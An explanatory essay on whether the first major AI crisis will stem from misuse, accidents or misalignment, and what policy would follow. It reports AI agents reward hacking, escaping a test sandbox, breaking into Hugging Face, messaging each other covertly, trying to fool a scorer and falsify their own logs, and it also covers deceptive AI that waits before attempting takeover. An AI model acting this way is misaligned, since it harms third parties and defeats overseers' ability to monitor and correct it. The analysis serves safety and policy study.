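# When the first AI crisis points to a different risk: misuse, accidents and misalignment

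## The claim and the background it needs

AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Many people in the field think that a very capable system with the wrong aims could disempower or kill humanity, and many also doubt that governments will restrain AI companies before something frightening happens. But that event may have little to do with a system's aims. A terrorist could use AI to design a weapon, or a faulty AI controller could black out a city. What would governments then do about the danger that alignment researchers fear most?

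The mismatch claim is that policies adopted after the first major AI crisis would do very little about misalignment. On this view, the crisis will probably involve misuse or an accident, and policymakers will then settle on content moderation or measures against harmful users and leave alignment aside. The opposing view is that any large shock makes stronger AI policy possible, whatever kind of risk it reveals. Both views rely on distinctions between kinds of harm that are harder to apply than to define.

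### Three kinds of harm

Misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a 2025 hacking campaign in which a coding agent made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, carried out most of the operation by itself.

An accident is unintended harm caused by error, malfunction or careless deployment, without the AI pursuing an aim against its operators' wishes. An example is a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian it failed to recognise.

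Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developers and operators did not want. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a variant of OpenAI's o1 model that lied, schemed and tried to overwrite its successor's weights. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model behaves.

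Intent distinguishes misuse fairly clearly from accidents and misalignment. Those two are harder to tell apart, because the difference depends on why a system did what it did. An agent that deletes a company's records may have garbled a command or may have been removing an obstacle to its task, and the result is the same in both cases. Even specialists can't always determine the reason. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, notes that the researchers who provoke deceptive behaviour in stress tests cannot fully explain why it emerges.

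Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing group Apollo Research, draw the same distinction in their work on loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. They say it could result from misalignment or from what they call pure malfunctions, which would still happen occasionally even if someone solved alignment. They also sort outcomes into three grades. "Deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain, while "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction, so only the first two grades would leave anyone to learn from the event.

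Lawmakers do not always distinguish between the causes. Stix and colleagues quote a 2025 bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that defines loss of control to include systems that act contrary to their instructions or programming, as well as systems that pursue their own goals or resist shutdown. This matters for the mismatch claim because a legislature that adopted such wording after a plain malfunction would also have covered misalignment, perhaps without meaning to.

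Some events fit two descriptions. Chatbots have fed the delusions of vulnerable users, in some cases until the user died by suicide. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counts this among the warning signs about AI, because the chatbots kept doing this after their operators had told them not to. A legislator who hears of the same deaths may see an unsafe consumer product and respond with content moderation, the rules and systems that remove or block harmful text, images and conversations.

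### Shocks, warning shots and windows

A shock is any sudden, widely noticed event that people credit to AI, whatever risk it shows. A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future AI risk vivid to the public or to decision-makers while there is still time to act. A shock therefore becomes a warning shot only if people see such a risk in it. The essayist Gwern made this point about Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, writing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so what alarms one observer is an easily patched bug to another. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay that argues against waiting for disasters to persuade people, adds that people need to have a picture of the risk beforehand to see what an event means.

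The words "while there is still time" also matter. In *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?*, Charbel-Raphaël and cozyfractal (2024) point out that AI development could pass a point of no return some time before any catastrophe, without anyone knowing. They count a warning shot as convincing only if more than half of policymakers then want to stop AI development, which is a very high standard. One researcher told them that an AI taking control of a data centre would be enough to change his or her mind, but they thought this would probably come too late. Very few events could meet that standard in time, but a shock can change a lot of policy without meeting it.

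A shock can affect policy in two ways that people often confuse. It can widen the Overton window, which is the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. It can also open a policy window, a short period in which a problem has enough attention for a government to pass measures that it would otherwise leave alone. Neither effect determines which measures pass. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* observes that the policies passed after a crisis are often those that are ready and look easy.

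That observation favours misuse controls, the measures aimed at harmful users: refusals, output filters, identity checks, account bans and restricted access. AI companies already run most of these, so governments can copy them. Alignment policy means public measures aimed at misalignment itself, such as tests of a model's aims, oversight of development inside laboratories, and limits on building systems that nobody can show to be safe. Alignment policy requires more work from legislatures, and it starts from a weaker position because, according to CSIS, policymakers are increasingly aware of misuse and have begun to address it but know less about misalignment.

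### The mismatch claim in four links

Put in full, the claim is a chain:

1. **Misuse or accidents come first.** The earliest event big enough to alarm governments involves a malicious person or a system that broke down, and no AI acting on unwanted aims.
2. **People read the event as showing that kind of risk.** Officials, journalists and companies explain it as a story about hackers, terrorists or defective products.
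3. **Governments write policy for that kind of risk.** They go after the harmful user, the harmful output or the particular fault.
4. **Little of that policy helps with misalignment, and the chance to act passes.** Carry-over, the extent to which a response to one kind of risk also reduces another, is small, and attention has moved on before anyone gets to alignment.

The claim requires every link in the chain to hold, so it is weaker than it sounds when told as a story. If each of the four links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the whole chain has only about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). But the last link can hold partially. The claim would mostly survive if misuse controls provided a fifth of the protection needed against misalignment, but very little of it would survive if they provided four fifths.

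The next two sections cover link 1, first the arguments about order and then the actual shocks of 2023 to 2026. Link 2 is tested in the section on how an event comes to be read as one kind of risk. The evidence on link 3 covers what governments did after misuse and content shocks, and what they did after AI models acted on their own. Three sections cover link 4. They examine the carry-over from misuse controls, older disasters that changed policy on a different risk, and whether any large shock helps alignment policy.

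*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a strong version of the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would leave its victims no chance to recover, so a disaster that people survive and learn from almost has to come from a much weaker AI. There is then a good chance that the response does nothing about superintelligence. They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. The AI companies might reply that the real risk was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist first had to jailbreak the model, which means tricking it into bypassing its safeguards, the companies might say that the trick worked only because the model was not smart enough to notice, and that the remedy is a smarter model.

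In both versions the disaster becomes a reason to build faster, which is worse for alignment than a law that fails to address it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It grades possible events by whether they are likely, timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected, whether people attribute them to AI, and whether they turn people against further AI development. A pandemic made with AI's help would be visceral. But investigators might never establish that AI was involved (the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute), a company might not have kept the incriminating conversations or might prefer to hide them, and AI would probably help with the medical response. An attack on critical infrastructure would be easier to trace to AI, but the most likely reaction is to buy more AI for defence. Anthropic also gave defence as its reason for continuing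 to develop models that hackers had misused.

These events and the reactions to them are imagined, and the people who imagined them already want a halt to frontier development. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their bioweapon story may be too cynical. The essay likewise predicts that patience with AI defences will run out if the attacks become bad enough.

### The opposing view

Legislators have more problems than they can deal with, and they put risks in the news ahead of risks that exist mainly in forecasts. On the opposing view, this shortage of attention is the main obstacle to all AI policy, including alignment policy, and a shock removes it. Ministers ask for briefings, committees hold hearings, and legislators sponsor proposals that seemed eccentric a month earlier. Advocates of alignment policy then need only persuade a government to make its response broad enough to cover alignment,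 instead of having to persuade it to act on a prediction.

*Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, argues that people care about the danger but are not paying attention or do not understand the situation. If so, a warning shot need not resemble the feared catastrophe, and the essay suggests that even job losses could create the political will to stop AI. Another essay with the same main title, on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on past shocks that changed institutions, using the Soviet launch of Sputnik as its example.

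The view can hold even if people misread the event. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of Iraq. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the Iraqi government, which had almost nothing to do with them, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians might similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. Iraq is an uncomfortable model for good policy, and Yudkowsky and Soares add that people inside governments must have the plan ready beforehand.

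Link 3 can hold while link 4 fails for a less cynical reason, if governments respond to shocks with general powers. An agency given access to unreleased models to check whether they help with bioweapons can use the same access to check whether they deceive their testers. The power to order a shutdown also works whatever the reason for the order.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a crisis uses up attention or adds to it. According to the mismatch claim, a crisis gives a government a single chance to act, which it uses on one problem before considering the matter dealt with. The opposing view is that each shock makes the next one count for more. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, described something like the second pattern in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). He doubted that the July 2026 incident,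 in which OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face, would produce regulation on its own. But it followed several other "wake-up moments" for US regulators, among them Anthropic's Mythos model, which had shown that it could find vulnerabilities in most digital infrastructure.

### The trade-off as a LessWrong reader put it

The discussion under the question that Charbel-Raphaël and cozyfractal posted on 13 April 2024 contains an early and unusually balanced statement of the problem. Peter Barnett had answered that a good warning shot would be a model caught copying its own weights out of the company's systems in a way that only an escape attempt could explain. This would show both impressive technical ability and clear misalignment. An AI that sometimes wrote insecure code would not be a good warning shot.

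A reader who replied to Barnett liked the examples but thought they suited an audience that already knew the theory. The reader suspected that national security officials might see a model copying its weights as an oddity that the company had caught and fixed. The reader expected them to worry more about AI that could generate novel weapons of mass destruction, somebody using AI to hack critical infrastructure or find software flaws that impressed the intelligence agencies, or a sudden jump in military capability.

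The reader then suggested that because shocks of this sort have less to do with misalignment, they may make it harder to argue for measures specific to it. They could also suddenly increase the US government's attention to AI, the resources it spends on understanding the threat, and its willingness to intervene in the race between developers. These two points are the mismatch claim and the opposing view. The reader called the whole thing speculation and did not say which effect would be larger.

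Another reply suggested that preparation could affect how officials read an event, because they also take alarm at events that their own analysts have named in advance as warning signs. If the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the US president, had listed a model's escape attempt as a sign of danger six months earlier, officials would recognize a real attempt as one.

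A study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which Charbel-Raphaël and cozyfractal cite, also shows how much the audience matters. Participants sceptical of AI risk would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. They would raise it only to 0.25% after a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. Evidence about what a system could do would change these forecasters' estimates more than a very large death toll would, which is roughly the reverse of what the reader expected from officials.

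The prediction about officials has held up fairly well. By July 2026, according to Fortune, the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA had both voiced grave concern about the hacking abilities of the latest models after the debut of Mythos. They feared what a person might do with Mythos, before any disaster had occurred. The Hugging Face break-in fits the prediction less well, because the models themselves did what nobody wanted, and if link 1 is right, an event like that should have come later. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, called the break-in a warning shot within days, and CNAS (2026) put alignment science first among four priorities for policymakers.

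## Why misuse and accidents were expected to come first

The first link of the mismatch claim is that misuse or an accident will alarm governments before misalignment does. People who expect this order usually argue that a malicious person needs only a capable tool, that accidents become more common as more people use AI, or that a system with harmful aims has a reason to hide them.

### What each kind of disaster requires

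A misuse disaster requires an AI system that can do serious damage and a person who wants to use it that way. Such people have always existed, so only the system is missing. A misalignment disaster requires an equally capable system that also has a harmful aim of its own and an opportunity to pursue it, such as access to important computers and operators who are not watching closely. If a tenth of the models able to do some kind of damage had such an aim, and a tenth of those got the opportunity, only one model in a hundred would cause a disaster by itself, while all hundred would be useful to a criminal.

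But criminals also have to get access to the model and past its refusals, and someone still has to make an AI-designed pathogen in a laboratory. The argument also assumes that outsiders can use a model as soon as it becomes dangerous. If a company keeps its most capable model for internal testing, almost no criminals can use it, but the model may still do something harmful during the tests, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. This reason for expecting misuse first therefore becomes weaker the longer companies hold back their best models.

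Misuse may also come to mind first because it is easy to picture. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that when people think about warning shots, they very often think of a pandemic. But being easy to picture doesn't make a disaster likely to happen soon.

### Accidents and the growth of AI use

Any system that people use millions of times will sometimes fail, and if its error rate stays the same, ten times as much use brings ten times as many failures. Reported incidents have risen with use. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) report that the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, recorded about 20 incidents a month in 2018, more than 500 by late 2023 and a peak of 844 in early 2024.

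By autumn 2026 the OECD monitor held about 18,100 incidents and hazards, but their share of all AI news had fallen. Totals like this include every kind of harm, not only accidents, and partly reflect how much journalists write about AI.

Error rates also change, because developers fix the failures that annoy their customers. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident timeline*, the share of reported incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. The number of accidents can rise while their share falls, but other kinds of harm have grown faster. Many accidents are also familiar. When a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, the police, insurers and transport regulator already know roughly what to do, and the event is unlikely to alarm a national government.

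### Would a deceptive system give any warning?

A misaligned system may also be deceptive. It could work out that people will correct it or shut it down if it reveals its aims, and so behave well until it is strong enough to achieve them. Its developers might then see no sign of trouble until it was too late to respond.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) built on this idea in an online question to other researchers, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* He asked for events that could make governments and AI researchers much more worried about existential risk. His own example was an AI about as smart as a very smart politician, which escapes and tries to take over the world but gets only as far as North Korea. He thought such scenarios were implausible because he saw a very narrow range of capability between systems too stupid to do frightening damage and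 systems too smart to fail. He expected that a system within that range would probably know it and wait. He thought the most likely exception was a system that had little to gain from waiting and so gambled on a 1% chance of success. He put the probability of something like this happening at about 5%.

That estimate depends on a demanding definition. Kokotajlo counted only events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who were then sceptical. One respondent thought that COVID-19 would probably fail this test as a warning about worse pandemics. By a more normal standard, the respondent expected plenty of large failures that looked like malice, such as AI employees embezzling funds, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. The respondent saw perhaps a 10–20% chance that all AIs would want to take over the world, in which case a failed attempt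 would be the only frightening thing anyone saw. The respondent thought it much more likely that developers would gradually eliminate the other failures until only patient, treacherous systems were left. Any warning would then have come from the earlier, lesser failures, and its value would depend on how far people were willing to generalise from them.

Another respondent pointed out that an AI might not understand that it runs on a particular machine. It could do a lot of damage and then destroy the data centre it depends on.

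In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gave a different reason to expect no warning. Takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human abilities to far greater ones. Hubinger expected the AIs of that period to be very similar, many of them copies or adaptations of the same system. If the first advanced system was deceptive and its developers missed this during training, the others would probably be deceptive too. They could coordinate fairly easily and all turn on people at once, and nobody could recover from that.

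A critic in the comments replied that this conclusion depends on a sudden jump in the AIs' combined abilities. If their abilities grow gradually, they should start trying to deceive people before they are good enough to avoid being caught. A competent system might also try a plan it expected to fail if its developers were about to replace it, or a researcher might demonstrate convincingly that a model was misaligned. The critic added that humans deceive one another all the time without waiting until they can take over the world.

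Hubinger thought similarity made most of these warnings less likely, because a coordinated defection is harder to bungle and a system that expects its replacement to have similar goals loses less by being replaced. He would count an event as a warning shot for deception only if a deployed model caused obvious, real-world harm while trying to evade detection. Finding deception in a laboratory would not count, just as studying reactor meltdowns there is different from having Chernobyl as an example.

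Another participant defended Hubinger by comparing the AIs to a ship's crew. The captain may get no warning of a mutiny, because the sailors keep quiet until there are enough of them to win. Nothing about the crew has to change suddenly. Similarly, an AI takeover attempt could come without warning if the AIs became good at deception and at judging their chances before they became good at taking over.

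The critic accepted that people might never see a failed takeover before a successful one, but did not think this mattered much, because smaller events could make people a lot more cautious. The other participant then suggested ranking warning shots from very minor to very major and giving a probability for each kind. The critic's answers assumed that AI abilities would grow without sudden jumps, and that nobody would have solved the problem in practice by the time AIs doing a significant amount of work could deliberately cause that level of damage.

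| Level | One of the critic's examples | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that the user would disapprove | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI blows up an "enemy building" after hiding its plan from all humans | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

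Much of the dispute was therefore about how bad an event has to be before it counts. The mismatch claim concerns any event that alarms governments, and an AI secretly blowing up a building would certainly alarm them. Hubinger's argument is strongest for takeover attempts and gives less reason to think that every lesser deception will stay hidden. But the critic's numbers don't show which would come first, because even if a major deception is 60% likely to happen at some point, a dozen misuse disasters could happen before it.

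Later writing on warning shots has given more reasons to expect clumsy early failures. Models have turned out to be very uneven. One that writes excellent attack code may still misjudge how people will react, or overrate its own abilities, and so attempt something that it can't finish. Companies also retrain and replace their models often. A model that expected retraining to change its aims would have little reason to wait, which is the gamble that Kokotajlo considered unlikely. (It might still wait if it trusted its successors to share its aims.)

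There is some evidence that AI systems do try too early. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described a 2026 case in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. This agent evidently wasn't waiting for a better opportunity, but we can't infer from failed attempts how many systems with greater capabilities are waiting.

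### A calculation of which kind comes first

The order depends on how often each kind of event happens and on how likely each event is to get widespread notice. A simple model combines the two. Let n_i be the number of events of kind i in a year, and let s_i be the chance that any one of them becomes salient enough to be a shock. The yearly rate of shocks of that kind is then

r_i = n_i × s_i

If events happen independently and at constant rates, the chance that the first shock is of kind i is

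P(i comes first) = r_i ÷ (the sum of the rates for all kinds)

The chance that the first shock is of kind i is r_i divided by the sum of the rates for all kinds. This is because, in any short interval, the chance of a shock of kind i is proportional to r_i, and the chance of a shock of any kind is proportional to the sum. Statisticians call such a series of independent arrivals a Poisson process, and Cebrian and colleagues used one to simulate the flow of AI risk reports to regulators.

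The numbers in this example are purely illustrative:

| Kind | Events a year | Chance of salience | Shocks a year | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 12 | 5% | 0.6 | 60% |
| Accident | 6 | 5% | 0.3 | 30% |
| Misalignment | 2 | 5% | 0.1 | 10% |

If misalignment events are so strange and frightening that 30% of them become salient, their rate rises to 0.6 shocks a year and the total rises to 1.5. Misuse and misalignment then each have a 40% chance of producing the first shock, and accidents have a 20% chance, even though misuse is still six times as common as misalignment. The usual arguments about order are mostly about how often events happen, rather than how likely each event is to become salient.

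The first shock also matters less if governments react to later ones. With the numbers in the table, misalignment has a 10% chance of coming first, but there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of the first five shocks involves it.

Real rates change as AI becomes more capable. If they all grow in proportion, the first shock comes sooner, but each type's chance of coming first stays the same. If only the misalignment rate doubles every year from 0.1 while the others stay constant, the chance that a misalignment shock comes first rises from 10% to about 19%. The increase is fairly small because some other shock usually happens within the first year or two.

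The model also treats events as independent, although a successful scam attracts imitators and a bad failure makes companies more careful. Salience changes too, because the hundredth deepfake scam gets less attention than the first. The model also requires every event to belong to exactly one kind. If a hacker sends an agent after one company and the agent attacks three others without being told to, the event could go in the misuse or misalignment row, and governments may follow whichever reading becomes popular.

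### What incident databases show

Public databases of AI incidents provide the closest thing to actual counts of events. The AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms and near-harms, has classified 988 incidents using a scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) puts the full collection at 1,366 distinct incidents from 5,499 reports by March 2026.

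Of the 988 incidents, 560 (57%) were unintentional, 416 (42%) were intentional, and 12 were in neither group. Under the scheme, AI was the main cause in 699 cases (71%) and humans in 281 (28%). The scheme defines AI as the cause whenever the risk arises from the system's own decisions or actions, including the generation of harmful content. A chatbot that makes something up can therefore qualify, so the 71% figure doesn't mean that misalignment is common.

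By category of risk, 283 incidents fall under malicious actors and misuse, and 261 under AI system safety, failures and limitations. Of those 261, 253 involve a lack of capability or robustness. At most eight involve anything else in the category, such as AIs pursuing their own goals in conflict with human ones. Even if all eight were of that sort, they would be only 0.8% of the total.

The balance has also been moving towards misuse. The share of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* puts it at about half of the full dataset. In the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) found that reports of malicious actors using AI had grown eightfold since 2022, more than any other kind. Scams and disinformation were prominent among them.

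More recent entries look similar. The database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, which *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts by theme. The largest groups were scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, and political influence operations, with 25. Errors in legal and other formal records accounted for 19, and robots, vehicles and other physical systems for 18. Only 11 came under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and that group mixes different kinds of harm. One entry concerns an agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's AI alignment director despite commands to stop, and another concerns a ransomware operation that ran on a language model.

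Atherton warns against reading these groups as frequencies, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, the batch has a large cluster from Kosovo because Atherton went back through local coverage after reports of manipulated election videos.

The labels are also open to some doubt, because language models assign the categories in the MIT figures. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human experts on ten incidents. All eight agreed with the experts' consensus on cause, intent and timing at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but ten incidents is a very small sample.

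Dependence on the press is a bigger problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor consist mainly of news articles, and that people systematically underreport AI harms. An incident usually gets into these collections because a journalist found it interesting. The counts therefore reflect both how often something happens and how much notice it gets, so they cannot simply serve as values of n_i in the formula.

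The coding schemes can also hide misalignment. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), general databases don't require information about how an agent failed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, separates harm from misuse from harm that occurred when a system was used within its intended purpose, and puts harm from errors, bias and design in the second group. Harm from an agent that did something nobody wanted during an ordinary task would probably go there too, alongside plain accidents.

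Researchers who look outside the news find many more cases. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour that is misaligned or covert but not necessarily both. They collected about 3.4 million posts with screenshots or links to chatbot conversations, and used language models to filter and score them. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold.

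Most of these incidents were minor. On a nine-point scale, 516 of them scored five, the lowest score that counted, and none scored nine. In the only one to score eight, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, then published a blog post shaming the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. The evidence also has weaknesses, since it comes from people who chose to post on one website, and some of the screenshots may be fake or misleading.

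Even so, the study weakens the idea that misaligned behaviour is rare. The average pace of those five months would produce about 1,700 incidents a year. If only one in 2,800 became salient, there would be 0.6 shocks a year, the same as for misuse in the illustrative table. Link 1 therefore depends heavily on such incidents remaining too small or too technical to alarm anyone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give a reason to think many will: news coverage favours events that are novel or emotional, involve a human story or do measurable harm, such as a death.

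Forecasts are of limited help in judging which would come first. Kokotajlo's 5% and the critic's 60% are estimates of whether a certain kind of misalignment event will happen at all, and neither is a comparison with misuse. Simon Mylius, who helped build the MIT classifications and worked on the X study, told Booth in January 2026 to expect many more cyberattacks that would together cause significant financial losses "in the very near future". Mylius gave no probability that they would come before a serious case of misalignment.

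## Which shocks came first, 2023 to 2026

The events of 2023 to 2026 allow a rough check on the forecast that misuse or an accident would alarm governments before misalignment did. The forecast matched events well until the summer of 2026. People used AI against other people, products failed, and misaligned behaviour appeared mostly when researchers provoked it in laboratories. Then OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Whether the forecast still holds depends on how one classifies the break-in and on what counts as alarming a government.

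### The record before July 2026

These are the main candidates before the break-in. They are prominent cases and not a representative sample.

| When | Event | Kind | Harm and reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A Belgian newspaper reports the suicide of a man who had talked to a chatbot for weeks | Accident (disputed) | One death; news in several countries |
| September 2023 | Classmates in Almendralejo, Spain, circulate AI-made nude images of girls | Misuse | More than 20 girls; international news |
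| October 2023 | A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco drags a pedestrian whom another car had hit | Accident | Serious injuries; national news |
| January 2024 | Sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X | Misuse | One victim; tens of millions of views |
| October 2024 and August 2025 | Parents sue Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of two teenagers | Accident (disputed) | Two deaths; national news and a Senate hearing |
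| November 2025 | Anthropic discloses a spying campaign that hackers ran largely through its coding agent | Misuse | About 30 targets, a few of them breached; international news |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Users of the chatbot Grok make sexual images of real women and children | Misuse | A very large number of victims; investigations in several countries |
| February 2026 | The security firm Gambit reports that a hacker used Claude to breach Mexican government agencies | Misuse | About 150 gigabytes of data; international news |

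The deaths are the hardest to classify. "Accident" is the least bad label, because the companies did not intend them and it is very difficult to establish how much a chatbot contributed to a suicide. The hacking cases are more clearly misuse. By Anthropic's account, the people behind the 2025 campaign worked for the Chinese state and chose the targets themselves. A human also directed the Mexican breach. Anthropic (2026) describes further cases of people abusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that the speed and breadth AI gives attackers at every stage of an operation are more dangerous than its ability to write attack code.

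None of the eight entries is a clear case of misalignment. If three in ten shocks involved misalignment, the chance of seeing none in eight would be only about 6% (0.7⁸). If one in ten did, as in the illustrative table in the previous section, the chance would be 43% (0.9⁸). The record up to early 2026 is therefore evidence against misalignment shocks having been common, but it is quite compatible with one happening fairly soon.

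### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public account of the break-in. The company had found an intruder in part of its production systems earlier that week and concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had run the whole operation. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement.

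At this point the event looked like misuse. Hugging Face wrote that it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. The company did not know which model was involved, but suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (20 July 2026) compared the event with earlier attacks that had used AI for single jobs, such as writing phishing emails. When Hugging Face's staff investigated, the safeguards on commercial models blocked their requests because they could not distinguish the staff from an attacker, so the staff used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2.

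OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. According to its August technical report, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alarm about strange activity in OpenAI's research systems. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that its intruder had taken those credentials. OpenAI publicly identified its models as responsible on 21 July.

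The models had been taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the filters that stop its public models from helping with hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access. From 8 July, the models gained access by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that OpenAI had given them for other purposes. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to the test. They then found login credentials that some Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and additional flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems.

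The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and gained administrator-level access to one group of machines. They took credentials for other systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also used accounts belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. This was a serious breach of one company's security, but it hurt nobody and did far less visible damage than several of the misuse cases in the table.

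Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was commercially available. Even inside OpenAI, very few people could use the research model, so criminals had no chance to misuse it first.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in places not meant for communication. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and a team at the company saw examples of both behaviours. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the internal service had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They blocked the routes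 they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July, one day before the escape. OpenAI admits that the managers responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Misaligned behaviour had therefore gone on for about two months before anyone outside the company could have been alarmed by it.

### What OpenAI and the outside investigators found

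In its statement of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepted that the models had been misaligned in a limited sense, describing their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The technical report calls the underlying behaviour reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing the task as its designers intended. The agents were supposed to attack the test's target software themselves, but they looked for a way to cheat.

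The report attributes this to an unusual combination of causes. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be very persistent, and agents were more likely to join the cheating the longer they worked. Messages from other agents then led more of them to join.

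OpenAI calls the July incident an outlier, and some of its evidence supports this. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its public products, the tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than 100-fold. But its review of the training records found that cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and serious unauthorised communication had all increased before the incident, during training runs that contributed to the main model. Some tasks rewarded such behaviour. In one, an agent had to make a post on a local social media site show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward.

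Two people from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control systems that may be misaligned, spent six days at OpenAI on an outside assessment. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched communicated with each other. About 700 of those 1,200 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

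OpenAI says that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the solutions online. But METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers for any task, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked and how to fool it. They wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer and to disqualify them for cheating. Some agents ended their own runs early, at the risk of failing, to give the others information about the scorer.

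The agents also recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, and they joined it anyway. This is the strongest evidence against calling the whole incident an accident, because the agents crossed a limit they had recognised. Many agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. They were nearly always trying to deceive the scorer, and both OpenAI and METR found little sign that they were trying to deceive people. Nothing in either report suggests that the agents had an aim beyond passing the test.

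The outside assessment was also fairly narrow. OpenAI limited it to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the incidents during training in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The company could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says that the report marks every removal that was important to the conclusions. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also say that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting decisions. They stand by their findings, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked the company's account of what happened before 26 June or after 13 July.

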